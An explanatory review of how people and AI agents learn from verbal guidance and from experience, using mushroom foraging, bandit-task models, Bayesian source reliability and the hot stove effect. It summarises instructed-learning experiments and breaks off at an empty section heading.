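# Learning from Instruction and from Experience in People and AI Agents

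## Two ways of learning about a new environment

People learn how an unfamiliar environment works mainly by being told about it and by acting in it and seeing what happens. Psychologists often study the two separately, the first as social or instructed learning and the second as trial-and-error or reinforcement learning, although most everyday learning mixes them. The same mixture now occurs in artificial intelligence (AI), where a software agent may follow written directions and read the results before acting again. Guidance is any verbal input about a task, such as a command, a factual claim, a warning or a tip. Experience is the outcomes a learner observes after its own actions.

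### The novice forager

A person gathering wild mushrooms for the first time can try what grows there, ask someone who knows, or do both.

Trial and error is a poor way to learn when some mistakes are fatal. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 suspected cases of amatoxin poisoning in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. Amatoxins are the liver poisons in the death cap and some related mushrooms. Three of the patients needed liver transplants and four died. California's poison control service typically hears of fewer than five cases a year. Stomach pain and vomiting often begin more than six hours after the meal, and liver failure can follow days later, so foragers often discover their mistake long after they have finished eating.

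Unlike talk, experience teaches foragers about their own woods and builds skill that people struggle to put into words. In *Mycological rationality*, Kaaronen (2020) surveyed 894 Finnish mushroom foragers. One wrote that identifying a species is "born from experience and practice" and depends partly on how the mushroom feels on the fingers and how it breaks when bent.

Those same foragers had learned a great deal from other people. When Kaaronen asked where they had learned to forage, 68% named their parents and 64% named foraging guides (they could tick several answers). The safety rule they gave most often, with 525 mentions, was to pick only mushrooms one can identify with certainty. Another 112 mentions were of a narrower rule, to avoid white mushrooms or treat them with extra caution, because they resemble the destroying angel, *Amanita virosa*, and one cap of that species can kill an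 adult. A forager who wrongly rejects an edible mushroom loses part of a dinner, while one who wrongly accepts a deadly mushroom may die, so a rule that throws out plenty of good food can still be a good rule. Kaaronen recruited through online foraging groups, so the figures apply to keen foragers rather than Finns in general, and a survey cannot show how many poisonings the rules prevented. But nine deaths in Finland between 1969 and 2017 is few for a country where over 40% of adults go mushroom hunting in a year.

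Experienced people can also need guidance in a new environment, because what they learned elsewhere may mislead them. Many of the Californian patients had foraged before in other countries, for mushrooms that looked much the same. One man of 49 died after eating mushrooms similar to those he had eaten in Mexico. Between them, the patients spoke at least six languages other than English, including Mixteco, Mam and Ukrainian, so health officials translated their warning posters.

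### Rewards, beliefs and models

Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. A *reward* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and the *value* of an action is the reward that the learner expects from it. The *prediction error* is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, illustrate the idea with an ice cream parlour. A customer expects 0.6 from the chocolate, the chocolate turns out to taste good, which counts as a reward of 1, and the prediction error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The customer then revises the value:

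new value = old value + α × prediction error

The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the latest outcome counts. With α = 0.5, the value of chocolate rises from 0.6 to 0.8. With α = 0, the customer learns nothing, and with α = 1, the value depends only on the last cone.

Most models turn values into choices with a rule that makes the higher-valued option more likely but not certain. The usual rule is softmax, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strictly choices follow values. If chocolate has a value of 0.8 and strawberry 0.6, a customer with β = 5 picks chocolate about 73% of the time, and a customer with β = 0 picks at random. The distinction between updating values and choosing matters because a friend's advice to "have the strawberry" could change what the customer learns from each cone, or only which cone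 the customer orders.

Experimenters often study this kind of learning with a *bandit task*, in which the player repeatedly chooses among options and must learn their payoffs by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine.

A second vocabulary describes beliefs. A Bayesian learner holds several hypotheses and gives each a probability. The *prior* is the learner's belief before the evidence, the *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and the *posterior* is the belief after the evidence. Suppose the novice thinks that a certain birch wood is equally likely to be a good spot, where chanterelles turn up on 80% of visits, or a poor one, where they turn up on 20%. The prior for "good" is 0.5. If the first visit yields chanterelles, the posterior is

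(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and a second success would raise it to about 0.94. Had a neighbour recommended the wood beforehand, the novice might have started above 0.5, which is the simplest way for words to enter the calculation.

Hypotheses can be about something much richer than one birch wood. A *world model* is a learner's internal account of how an environment works, used for predicting and planning. With a world model, the learner can judge actions it has never tried. For example, a forager who knows that cooking does not destroy the amatoxins in death caps can rule out eating them boiled, fried or in soup. A learner that stored only a separate value for each dish would have to eat the soup to learn that it is poisonous.

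A *language model agent* is an AI system in which a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, chooses actions step by step and reads their results. For example, a coding assistant might read a project's instructions, run a test, and rewrite the code when the test fails. Such an agent often receives both guidance and experience as text.

### Learning a task from words alone

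Adults can often perform a task correctly on their first attempt from a description alone. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012) proposed the title of their paper, *Rapid instructed task learning*, as the name for this ability. They treat learning a task as a search through the tasks it could be. In their example, a learner must find the one correct pairing of a signal with a response among sixteen. Trial and error takes sixteen attempts in the worst case, but a learner told "Point left when you see a hollow diamond" needs only one. A macaque, by contrast, needs weeks or months to learn to respond when a picture matches an earlier one, which a person can do immediately after hearing the rule. The bonobo Kanzi, who understood dozens of English words, did better than macaques. He carried out simple spoken requests with 74% accuracy, about the level of a child of two and a half.

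Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, tested the ability with rules that nobody could have guessed. In their first experiment, 30 people worked through 36 rounds. Each round began with six new German nouns, and the position of a noun on the screen showed which of three keys went with it. A green noun meant "press this key" and a red noun meant "press any key but this one". Participants pressed nothing at this stage. Four of the nouns then came back four times each, and participants had to respond to them. They got no feedback until the end of this phase, so they could only have learned the rules from the instructions. Practice made them faster, but their accuracy did not change measurably between the first repetition and the fourth. They were slower on the prohibitions, which left them to work out what to do instead,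 than on the positive rules, and four repetitions did not close the gap.

People can take in only a limited amount this way. In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) found that participants made more errors and responded more slowly when given ten such rules at a time instead of four, and that they had still not caught up by the fourth repetition.

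In the position paper *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) conjectures that evolution gave humans a bias towards following instructions. This bias would resemble the one that developers give language models through instruction tuning, which is further training on written instructions paired with suitable responses. Kumar offers testable predictions but no new data.

### Commands and claims

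In the key-pressing experiments, the instructions could not be wrong, because the experimenters who gave the rules also decided which keys counted as correct. A forager's parents don't decide which mushrooms are edible, so their instructions can be wrong. The kind of guidance a speaker gives matters when it can be wrong about the environment.

An *instruction* names an action to take or avoid, such as "do not pick white mushrooms". A *description* states how the environment works, such as "some white mushrooms here are deadly". When an instruction is a command, people may follow it because of the authority of the person who gave it, such as a parent, an employer or an experimenter. A description is a claim, and its strength as evidence depends on the speaker's knowledge and honesty. Disobeying a command is therefore different from disbelieving a claim. A child who picks a white mushroom to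 draw it can disobey a parent while still believing the parent's warning about poison. A dinner guest who doubts the host's warning about a mushroom may still leave it on the plate out of politeness.

Some bandit tasks tell the player to choose an option without implying anything about its value. In the task text of *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), the player is told which slot machine to choose on the first four trials of each game and then chooses freely for either one or six trials. Forced presses on machine M might yield 41 and 38 points, and a forced press on machine G might yield 12. A sensible player presses G when told to, notes the 12 points, and goes back to M when free to choose.

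Ordinary advice often combines a command with a factual claim. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), an experienced forager says, "Never touch the red ones with white spots; they're deadly". People can also remember the command without the claim. One of Kaaronen's respondents wrote, "I do not pick white mushrooms. I don't know why." At least in Finland, this rule protects the respondent as well as the full explanation would. But someone who knows that the rule exists because white mushrooms can look like the destroying angel can also work out that the white champignons in a supermarket are fine, and that a wood where the destroying angel does not grow may call for a different rule.

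The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. A parent who forbids white mushrooms presumably has a reason, so the command is also evidence about the mushrooms. In an experiment, a participant may keep choosing the option the experimenter recommended, even after it has given poor rewards. The participant may still believe the option is good, or may only think the experimenter wants it chosen. The experimenter often cannot tell which from the choices alone.

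### Misleading and incomplete guidance

Guidance is misleading when believing it gives a learner a false belief about the task. It can be a plain falsehood, such as "boiling makes a death cap safe", or it can be true in one place and false in another. Kaaronen mentions visitors to Finland who took whiteness as a sign that a mushroom was edible, probably because they knew white champignons from home. The Finnish rule is the opposite, and several of the visitors poisoned themselves with the destroying angel.

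Other guidance goes out of date, though it can be hard to tell when. People have eaten the yellow tricholoma, *Tricholoma equestre*, since medieval times. In 2001 a medical report linked the mushroom to twelve poisonings with severe muscle damage, three of them fatal. France, Spain and Italy then warned the public against it, according to *The Yellow Knight Fights Back*. *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species* (Nieminen and Mustonen, 2020) reports that a Finnish field guide changed its advice fairly quickly, but older copies lack the change. Yet *The Yellow Knight Fights Back* defends the mushroom as edible, and Nieminen and Mustonen describe a Polish study that found no harm to people. The newer advice may therefore be the mistaken one, so a forager who owns both editions cannot simply trust the later one.

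Guidance can be accurate but incomplete. Finnish mushroom books recommend most milk caps, a common group of woodland mushrooms, for eating after boiling. A friend who passes on the recommendation without mentioning the boiling has said nothing false. In California, a warning that described only the death cap would have been accurate but would have omitted the western destroying angel, *Amanita ocreata*, which poisoned five of the 39 patients.

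False and incomplete statements need different remedies. A learner who tests a false statement will find that it conflicts with experience, which is a signal to stop trusting it. Experience never gives that signal when a statement is true but incomplete. If a forager has been warned only about death caps, each one the forager finds confirms the warning, and the harm comes from assuming that no other species is dangerous.

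### Open questions about guidance and experience

Guidance might act at any of three points in learning. It might set an option's value before the learner first tries it. It might change how much each later outcome counts, so that a disappointing result from a recommended option barely lowers its value. Or it might leave the values alone and bias the choice toward the recommended option. All three would make a person follow bad advice for a while, but they differ in what the person has learned by the end, and so in how the person chooses once the adviser has gone.

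How quickly experience corrects mistaken guidance depends heavily on the direction of the error. A forager who hears that a poisonous mushroom is safe will discover the mistake by eating it and getting sick, but one who hears that a safe mushroom is poisonous will avoid it and may never learn otherwise.

It is also unclear how closely AI agents resemble people in these respects. There is some reason to expect a resemblance, because language model agents have learned from text that people wrote and developers have trained them to follow instructions. But many of these agents do not update their parameters while they work, and retain what they have just experienced only as text they can reread. Such an agent does not update a running value for each action, as the ice cream customer does, so even when its choices match a person's, it may have reached them through a different process.

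## Theory: how an ideal learner would combine statements with observations

A sentence and a series of rewards are different kinds of evidence, so a learner must express both in the same terms before combining them. Bayesian theory expresses both as probabilities. An ideal learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the best expected results. Hardly anyone reasons this way in detail, but the ideal is a useful standard because bad guidance would do some of its harm even to a learner that reasoned perfectly.

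### Turning a hint into numbers

Ho and Gureckis (2023), in *Learning from language and experience*, built such a learner for a bandit task. Each option, or "arm", pays rewards that vary around a fixed mean. The learner knows how much the rewards vary but not the means, and it has a hint in English. Its belief about the means is

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of the rewards × exp(f)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and f is a function that scores how well each possible set of means fits the hint. A perfect fit scores 0 and a flat contradiction scores minus infinity. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0, a set of means that fits keeps its probability and one that contradicts the hint loses all of it.

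For "arm 3 is the best", f is 0 if arm 3 has the highest mean and −∞ otherwise. For "arm 1 is similar to arm 2", f is −|μ₁ − μ₂|, the negative of the gap between the two means. A gap of 1 point multiplies the probability by 0.37, and a gap of 5 multiplies it by 0.007. Ho and Gureckis wrote these functions by hand. Their choices matter because the word "similar" doesn't specify how close two means must be. With this function, measuring the same rewards in cents instead of dollars would multiply f by 100, making the hint much stricter.

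Calculating the posterior exactly is usually too hard, so the learner approximates it in two stages. It begins by ignoring the hint and updating its belief about each arm from the rewards alone. If the prior and the rewards both follow normal distributions, there is a simple formula for this, which statisticians call a conjugate update:

new variance = 1 / (1/prior variance + n/reward variance)

new mean = new variance × (prior mean/prior variance + total reward/reward variance)

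Here n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm. Suppose the learner estimates an arm's mean reward at 50, with a variance of 400, and individual rewards vary around the true mean with a variance of 100. A single reward of 40 moves the estimate to 42 and cuts its variance to 80.

The learner then draws many sets of means at random from these beliefs and weights each set by exp(f). Under "arm 3 is the best", the set (42, 38, 55) gets a weight of 1 and the set (42, 38, 40) gets 0. Under "arm 1 is similar to arm 2", both sets get exp(−4), or about 0.02. After the learner rescales the weights to add up to 1, they approximate the posterior.

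The learner chooses an arm by *Thompson sampling*. It draws one set from the weighted collection and picks the arm with the highest mean in that set. Its probability of picking an arm therefore equals the probability it assigns to that arm being the best.

Ho and Gureckis simulated a task with three arms whose mean rewards were 40, 41 and 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Each agent had 20 trials and received a helpful hint, a misleading hint or none. Ho and Gureckis ran 20 agents 100 times for each hint and tracked how often they chose the best arm. The size of the effect depended on the hint, as follows from the equations. An agent that hears "arm 3 is the best" picks arm 3 from the first trial. An agent that hears that arms 1 and 2 are similar can learn about both by trying one, but it still has to discover that arm 3 is the best.

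The same equations make an all-or-nothing hint impossible to overturn. Suppose an agent in this task is told, falsely, that arm 1 is the best. It gives a weight of 0 to every set of means in which another arm is better, so it picks arm 1 on all 20 trials and earns about 800 points instead of 1,200. As it correctly learns that arm 1 gives about 40 points, its belief about arm 3 gets worse, because it concludes that arm 3 must give less. Even if someone forced it to try arm 3, no number of high rewards would correct this belief, because multiplying a weight of 0 by any likelihood gives 0.

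Su, Ho and Gureckis (2025), in *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*, changed the last term to exp(γf), where γ sets how heavily a person weighs hints. This softens a graded hint such as "similar", but has no effect on an all-or-nothing hint, since any positive γ times −∞ is still −∞. In one of their games, five arms had means of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70, and a misleading hint ranked the arm worth 20 above the arm worth 60. The simulated learner chose the best arm more often as the game went on, and Su and colleagues concluded that it had learned the hint was untrue. The result doesn't show this, because the hint did not mention the arm worth 70, and a learner could find that arm while still believing the hint.

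### Allowing for an unreliable speaker

The remedy is to include *source reliability*, r, the probability that what a speaker says is correct. The learner gives a weight of r to sets of means that agree with the statement and 1 − r to those that contradict it, instead of 1 and 0. With r = 0.9, a contradicted set keeps a weight of 0.1, and enough rewards that fit it can make it probable again. With r = 0.5, the weights are equal, so the statement doesn't change the learner's beliefs.

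Take an option that pays out with probability 0.8 or 0.3, which the learner at first considers equally likely. A speaker says 0.8. If r = 0.9, the odds in favour of 0.8 become 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. A loss has a probability of 0.2 if the speaker is right and 0.7 if the speaker is wrong, so each loss multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Each win multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The odds after a run of losses are:

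| Losses in a row | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 | infinite |
| 1 | 2.6 | 28 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.73 | 8.1 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.21 | 2.3 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.66 | infinite |

Odds below 1 mean the learner thinks the speaker was probably wrong. Two straight losses are enough at r = 0.9, and four at r = 0.99.

Losses seldom come in an unbroken run, so the average time is longer. A win adds 0.98 to the log odds and a loss subtracts 1.25. If the option's true probability of winning is 0.3, the average change is 0.3 × 0.98 − 0.7 × 1.25, or about −0.58 per trial. The log odds start at 2.2 for r = 0.9 and 4.6 for r = 0.99, so the learner reaches even odds after about 4 and 8 trials respectively. (The exact averages are 4.6 and 9.0, because the last loss usually carries the odds past even.) Cutting the speaker's assumed error rate from one in ten to one in a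 hundred only doubles the delay. As long as the learner follows the advice and sees the results, it can trust a speaker a great deal, though not absolutely, without being misled for long.

Correction is slower if the learner hears about the results from someone else. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026), players chose between two slot machines but did not see the results. Computerised informants told them whether they had won, and each informant was truthful on 100%, 75% or 50% of trials. A loss reported by the 75% informant would multiply the odds in the example above by 0.35/0.6, or 0.58, so it would take five reported losses, instead of two observed ones, to overturn a promise made with r = 0.9. An ideal learner would ignore the 50% informant, but people learned from it in one of the two experiments.

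### False promises and false warnings

The learner now also has a second, familiar option that pays with probability 0.55. This is halfway between 0.8 and 0.3, so a learner that always takes the better-looking option will switch at the point where it considers 0.8 and 0.3 equally likely for the first option.

If a speaker with r = 0.9 falsely promises that the new option wins with probability 0.8, the learner tries it, loses often, and leaves after 4.6 trials on average, having given up 0.25 of a reward per trial, or a little over one reward in all. If the option really does win with probability 0.8 but the speaker falsely warns that the probability is 0.3, the learner expects 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 from it and takes the familiar option, whose results provide no evidence about the warning. After a hundred trials the odds that the warning is true are still 9 to 1, and the learner has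 lost about 25 rewards. Three straight wins on the new option would have reversed the belief, but the learner never tries it.

Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described it for learners that had a bad experience of their own, but a warning has the same effect. Because learners repeat what succeeded, they are biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and novel ones. A learner can therefore seem to dislike risk when it has merely had bad luck early on. This can happen even after good advice. If the promise of 0.8 is true, a learner that always takes the better-looking option still has about a 7% chance of an early run of losses that drives it away from that option for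 good.

A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all its samples is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up with a negative average. This happens because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. An initial average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more samples, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more.

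This learner takes a simple average and doesn't give small samples less weight, as it should. A Bayesian learner does, and Denrell proves that its beliefs are unbiased when averaged over many learners. But if payoffs and priors are normally distributed and a better first impression leads to more sampling, most Bayesian learners still form estimates below the true average for options of that kind. The average over all learners stays unbiased because a minority overestimate by a larger amount.

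Occasional experiments help a learner correct a false warning. In the example above, Thompson sampling would at first try the option on about one trial in ten after a warning and nine in ten after a promise. It would therefore discover a false warning eventually, but much more slowly than a false promise. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, calculated the worst-case *regret*, the total reward that a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. With two options, two hypotheses, T trials and a prior probability p on the true hypothesis, it grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. In the example above, p is r if the speaker is right and 1 − r if the speaker is wrong. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about 3.2 if the statement is false and divides it by about 3.2 if the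 statement is true. The case they use to prove the limit for small p is in effect a false warning. One option gives a reward half the time under either hypothesis, and the other does so slightly more often, but the learner thinks that it probably does so less often.

Denrell and March point out that a learner that adapts slowly or imprecisely gives options that look unpromising more of a chance, but also stays longer with options that really are bad.

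People do not always fall into this trap where the theory predicts it. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The first 16 draws were 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, which was meant to make one bag seem better. Participants then chose for themselves. A false preference persisted when they were trying to avoid losses, but not when they were trying to win money. In the theory, only the difference between the options matters, so both versions should have given the same result.

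### When a warning is worth testing

An ideal learner may still decide never to test a warning. Suppose a speaker with r = 0.9 warns a forager that a mushroom is harmful, and that the forager had previously thought this as likely as not. There is now a 10% chance that the mushroom is edible. If it is, the forager gains 1 unit of enjoyment from each of 100 future meals. If it is not, the first taste costs D units and the forager never eats it again. The expected gain from tasting it is

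0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × D = 10 − 0.9D

which is positive only if D is below about 11. If the mushroom merely tastes bad (D = 2), the forager should try it. If it can kill (D = 10,000), the expected gain is −8,990, and the speaker would have to be wrong more than 99% of the time before tasting it made sense. The forager should leave it alone for life, even though one warning in ten from this speaker is false and will go uncorrected. The number of future meals matters too. With only ten left, tasting pays only if D is below about 1.1.

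The forager has safer ways to find out whether the mushroom is edible. One is to ask the speaker, "How do you know?" Suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the speaker is repeating a rule from another country. Learning this would raise the probability that the mushroom is edible to 50%. Otherwise, the speaker has seen someone fall ill, and learning that would lower the probability to 2%. (The probability before the answer is the weighted average of these, 10%.) The forager could also show the mushroom to an expert who approves 90% of edible specimens and one in 10,000 harmful ones. The table gives the most that each option would be worth to the forager.

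| If the warning is true | Expected gain from tasting | Worth of asking the speaker | Worth of asking the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad taste (D = 2) | 8.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A day's illness (D = 20) | −8 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Death (D = 10,000) | −8,990 | 0 | 8.1 |

Information has value only if it could change what the learner does. The speaker's answer is worthless when the risk is a bad taste, because the forager will try the mushroom anyway, and when the risk is death, because nobody should eat a mushroom with a 50% chance of being deadly. It is valuable only for risks between these two. The expert is worth consulting even about a deadly mushroom, but only because the expert so rarely calls a harmful one safe. If the expert did so one time in a hundred, relying on the verdict would add an expected loss of 90 units for a gain of 9, and the forager would do better to ignore it. A test of a serious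 warning must therefore take little effort, be reversible, and almost never give a false all-clear.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied learning when some mistakes are irreparable. In most learning theory, an algorithm is acceptable if its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. That standard is too lenient here, because even a 1% risk of catastrophe per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. In their model, the learner tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of the chances in each round. In any round, it can ask a mentor to show it what they would do. The model also assumes that the action the mentor would take in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one they would take in the present situation.

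Their first result is that, in general, a learner that asks the mentor less and less often is still nearly certain under that assumption to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's way of acting is also simple enough to learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting, there is an algorithm that becomes almost as safe as the mentor over time while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

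But this guarantee is only relative to the mentor. The learner never observes how safe its actions were, so although it avoids the mistakes of trial and error, it cannot find out that its mentor is mistaken or needlessly cautious, and it keeps the mentor's errors.

### Where reliability comes from

All these calculations take r as given, but a learner rarely knows how reliable a speaker is. One approach is to judge reliability by how plausible the speaker's claim sounds. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Suppose a listener is 80% confident that a source is reliable and hears it make a claim the listener had thought 10% likely. If a random source would make the claim half the time, the listener's belief in the claim rises to 50% and trust in the source falls to 44%. People seem to reason in roughly this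 way. *The Bi-directional Relationship* (2018) reports that they infer a source's reliability from how expected its claim is, and weigh the claim by that reliability.

This method works against the most useful guidance, because a speaker who knows something surprising loses trust for saying it. It also doesn't work very well in general. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) simulated listeners that each heard ten reports from one source. When the listeners had no prior information about the claim, those that adjusted their trust were hardly more accurate than those that kept it fixed at about two thirds. None of the listeners could recognise a consistent liar, because a listener that starts out trusting will take consistent lies as truths. A record of whether the source's past claims were true would solve much of this problem, but these listeners had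 none.

With such a record, learning r is mostly counting. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) models a learner that updates its beliefs about the world and about the source together. If the learner always finds out the truth afterwards, it only needs to count how often the source was right. For example, a learner that starts as if it had already seen two correct reports and one false one, and then sees nine correct and one false, arrives at r = 11/13, or about 0.85. Some simulated agents learn an adviser's reliability in much the same way. But the hot stove effect interferes here too, because a learner that heeds every warning never finds out which warnings were false. It can therefore build up a record of a speaker's promises but not of the speaker's warnings.

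### What a speaker leaves out

The theory also does not specify whether silence counts as evidence. The hint function f scores only what someone said. To learn from what the person left out, the learner needs a *speaker model*, an estimate of what a person with a given belief would probably say.

Suppose a wood has a 20% chance of containing a deadly mushroom, and a neighbour describes the wood without mentioning one. If the neighbour would mention such a danger 90% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to

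(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024

If the neighbour knows about half the dangers, and so would mention this one 45% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.12. If the neighbour knows nothing about mushrooms, it stays at 0.2. Teaching experiments test whether people make such inferences from what a teacher omits.

A speaker's choice of words can be informative. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) models a speaker who helps a listener choose among mushrooms whose features determine their reward. The speaker gives either an instruction or a description, whichever will earn the listener more over its remaining choices. An instruction like "Pick that one" may be best for a listener with a single choice to make, while a fact about spotted mushrooms also helps with later choices. A listener that knows how the speaker chooses can infer from the words what the speaker knows about the rewards.

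Writing down by hand what people would say in every situation is impractical, so Colas and colleagues use a language model as the speaker model. But even a good model of how people talk is not enough to determine what a particular speaker knows. A neighbour might not mention the western destroying angel, a poisonous mushroom, because they have searched the wood and found none, or because they have never heard of it.

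## Choice experiments with false or outdated instructions

An ideal learner that considered a speaker 90% reliable would abandon a false instruction after about five trials, provided it could see the results. People often take much longer. Psychologists call it *instruction bias* when a person continues to favour what someone told them more than their own outcomes justify.

### Rules that outlast their payoffs

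The oldest experiments on the subject come from behaviour analysts, psychologists who study how consequences shape what people and animals do. They compared behaviour that follows a verbal rule, which they call *rule-governed*, with behaviour that people had learned from payoffs alone.

In 1979 Mark Galizio had volunteers turn a handle to put off small losses of money. Labels showed how long each turn would delay the next loss, and the volunteers followed them when they were accurate. Galizio then made the labels false. People kept turning the handle as directed when there were no longer any losses to avoid, and stopped following the labels only when doing so began to lose them money.

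In 1981, Eliot Shimoff, Charles Catania and Byron Matthews compared two ways of getting students to press a key slowly. Some students learned to press slowly because only slow pressing paid, while others were told to. When the experimenters relaxed the requirement, the students who had learned from the payoffs generally sped up, but those who had been instructed generally did not.

A student who always presses slowly may never find out that fast pressing now earns rewards, so this could be another case of the hot stove effect. That explanation works less well for an experiment that Steven Hayes and colleagues published in 1986. They rewarded 55 students for pressing a button quickly at some times and slowly at others, and then stopped all rewards, which any student could notice. Only students who had worked out the pattern for themselves changed how they pressed. Those who had been given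 the correct pattern as an instruction kept following it, but no other way of pressing would have earned anything either, so they only wasted effort.

To show that people hold on to guidance against the evidence, an experiment must include choices where following the guidance earns less reward and can be told apart from following experience. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) did this with a choice task in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*. They falsely told participants that one symbol had the highest, or the lowest, chance of reward, and the claim kept influencing choices despite experience to the contrary.

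### One false claim among six symbols

The task is now called the instructed probabilistic selection task. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, used a three-stage version with six Japanese characters, which they labelled A to F for their own use.

1. **Introduction.** The computer shows each character alone for five seconds. With character D, the screen adds: "This symbol has the best chance of being correct." The claim is false.
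2. **Training.** The characters appear in three fixed pairs, AB, CD and EF. The participant picks one of the two and learns whether the choice was correct. A, C and E are correct more often than their partners, but not always. Each pair comes up 80 times, in random order.
3. **Test.** All 15 possible pairings appear six times each, without feedback.

C has the same chance of being correct as E, and D has the same chance as F. Nobody says anything about E or F, so any difference between the two pairs measures the effect of the false claim.

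Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, used four pairs and a different letter for the recommended symbol. That symbol was correct 30% of the time and its partner 80%. Before they began, participants also had to pass a quiz by picking the symbol they had been told was best, and a wrong answer restarted the instructions.

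Psychologists call the claim about D an instruction, but it is really a description, because it names no action.

Tardiff and colleagues tested 126 people and analysed 103, after excluding 23 who missed too many trials or failed to reach a modest standard on the two pairs without advice. The results therefore do not come from inattentive people. A typical participant chose the better symbol about 66% of the time on EF but about 43% of the time on CD, which is worse than guessing.

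Participants learned from their losses, but slowly. By Tardiff and colleagues' regression estimates, accuracy on CD was about 36% in the first 20 trials and 49% in the last 20. It took participants about 60 trials with the pair to choose the better symbol about as often as the worse one.

The bias persisted at test. When D appeared with F, the odds were 4.9 to 1 that a typical participant would choose D, although both had been correct equally often and neither choice was a mistake. The bias also led to errors when D appeared with A or E, both of which had been correct more often. Participants rejected D in about 53% of these choices, while they rejected F in about 79% of the equivalent ones.

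Advice that seems to work at first may be even harder to abandon. Staudinger and Büchel reported in 2013 that bad advice did more harm when people's early outcomes happened to confirm it. An ideal learner would show some of this effect too, since early wins are evidence for the advice.

### Where the advice might act

Researchers have proposed at least five accounts of how advice affects these choices. All of them modify the ordinary reinforcement learner, which has a learning rate α and a softmax strictness β. Q is the value of an option, D is the recommended option, and r is the reward, which in the symbol task is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an incorrect one.

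**Altered starting value.** The advice raises Q(D) before the first trial and does nothing afterwards. Bolenz and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that a parlour's white chocolate ice cream is delicious, and so gives it a starting value of 0.8 and the other flavours 0. The effect of the advice shrinks each time the person tries the option. With a learning rate of 0.1, 12% of it remains after 20 tries.

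**Outcome bonus.** The learner adds a constant b to every outcome of the recommended option:

new Q(D) = old Q(D) + α × (r + b − old Q(D))

Wins count for more than they should, and losses count for less. A loss smaller than the bonus can even make the person more likely to choose the option again. The value of D therefore settles at its true average plus b.

**Learning bias.** The learner overreacts to wins on D and underreacts to losses:

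after a win: new Q(D) = old Q(D) + α × k × (1 − old Q(D))

after a loss: new Q(D) = old Q(D) + (α / m) × (0 − old Q(D))

Here k and m are numbers from 1 to 10, and the learner is unbiased when both equal 1. The usual version also allows α to differ between wins and losses. Doll and colleagues call it a confirmation bias when the learner amplifies outcomes that agree with the advice and shrinks those that do not.

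**Bayesian hypothesis testing.** The learner keeps an accurate but uncertain estimate of how often D wins, and abandons D only when confident that it wins less than half the time. It compares 0.5 with

mean of the estimate + φ × standard deviation of the estimate

and becomes more likely to choose the other symbol once this sum falls below 0.5. The number φ sets how much confidence the learner demands. Suppose φ is 2 and the learner starts out regarding all win rates as equally likely. After 3 wins and 7 losses, the sum is 0.33 + 2 × 0.13 = 0.59, and the learner stays with D. After 9 wins and 21 losses, it is 0.31 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.47, and the learner leaves. In the full model old outcomes also fade from memory, which limits how confident the learner can become.

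**Decision bias.** The learner values D correctly but adds a fixed amount ρ when choosing:

P(D over C) = exp(β(Q(D) + ρ)) / [exp(β(Q(D) + ρ)) + exp(βQ(C))]

The learner switches to C only when the value of C exceeds the value of D by more than ρ.

Once values have settled, a learner with an outcome bonus of 0.3 chooses exactly like one with a decision bias (ρ) of 0.3. The two differ mainly at the start, because the bonus builds up only as the learner tries the option, while the decision bias is at full strength from the first trial.

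### Same choices, different beliefs

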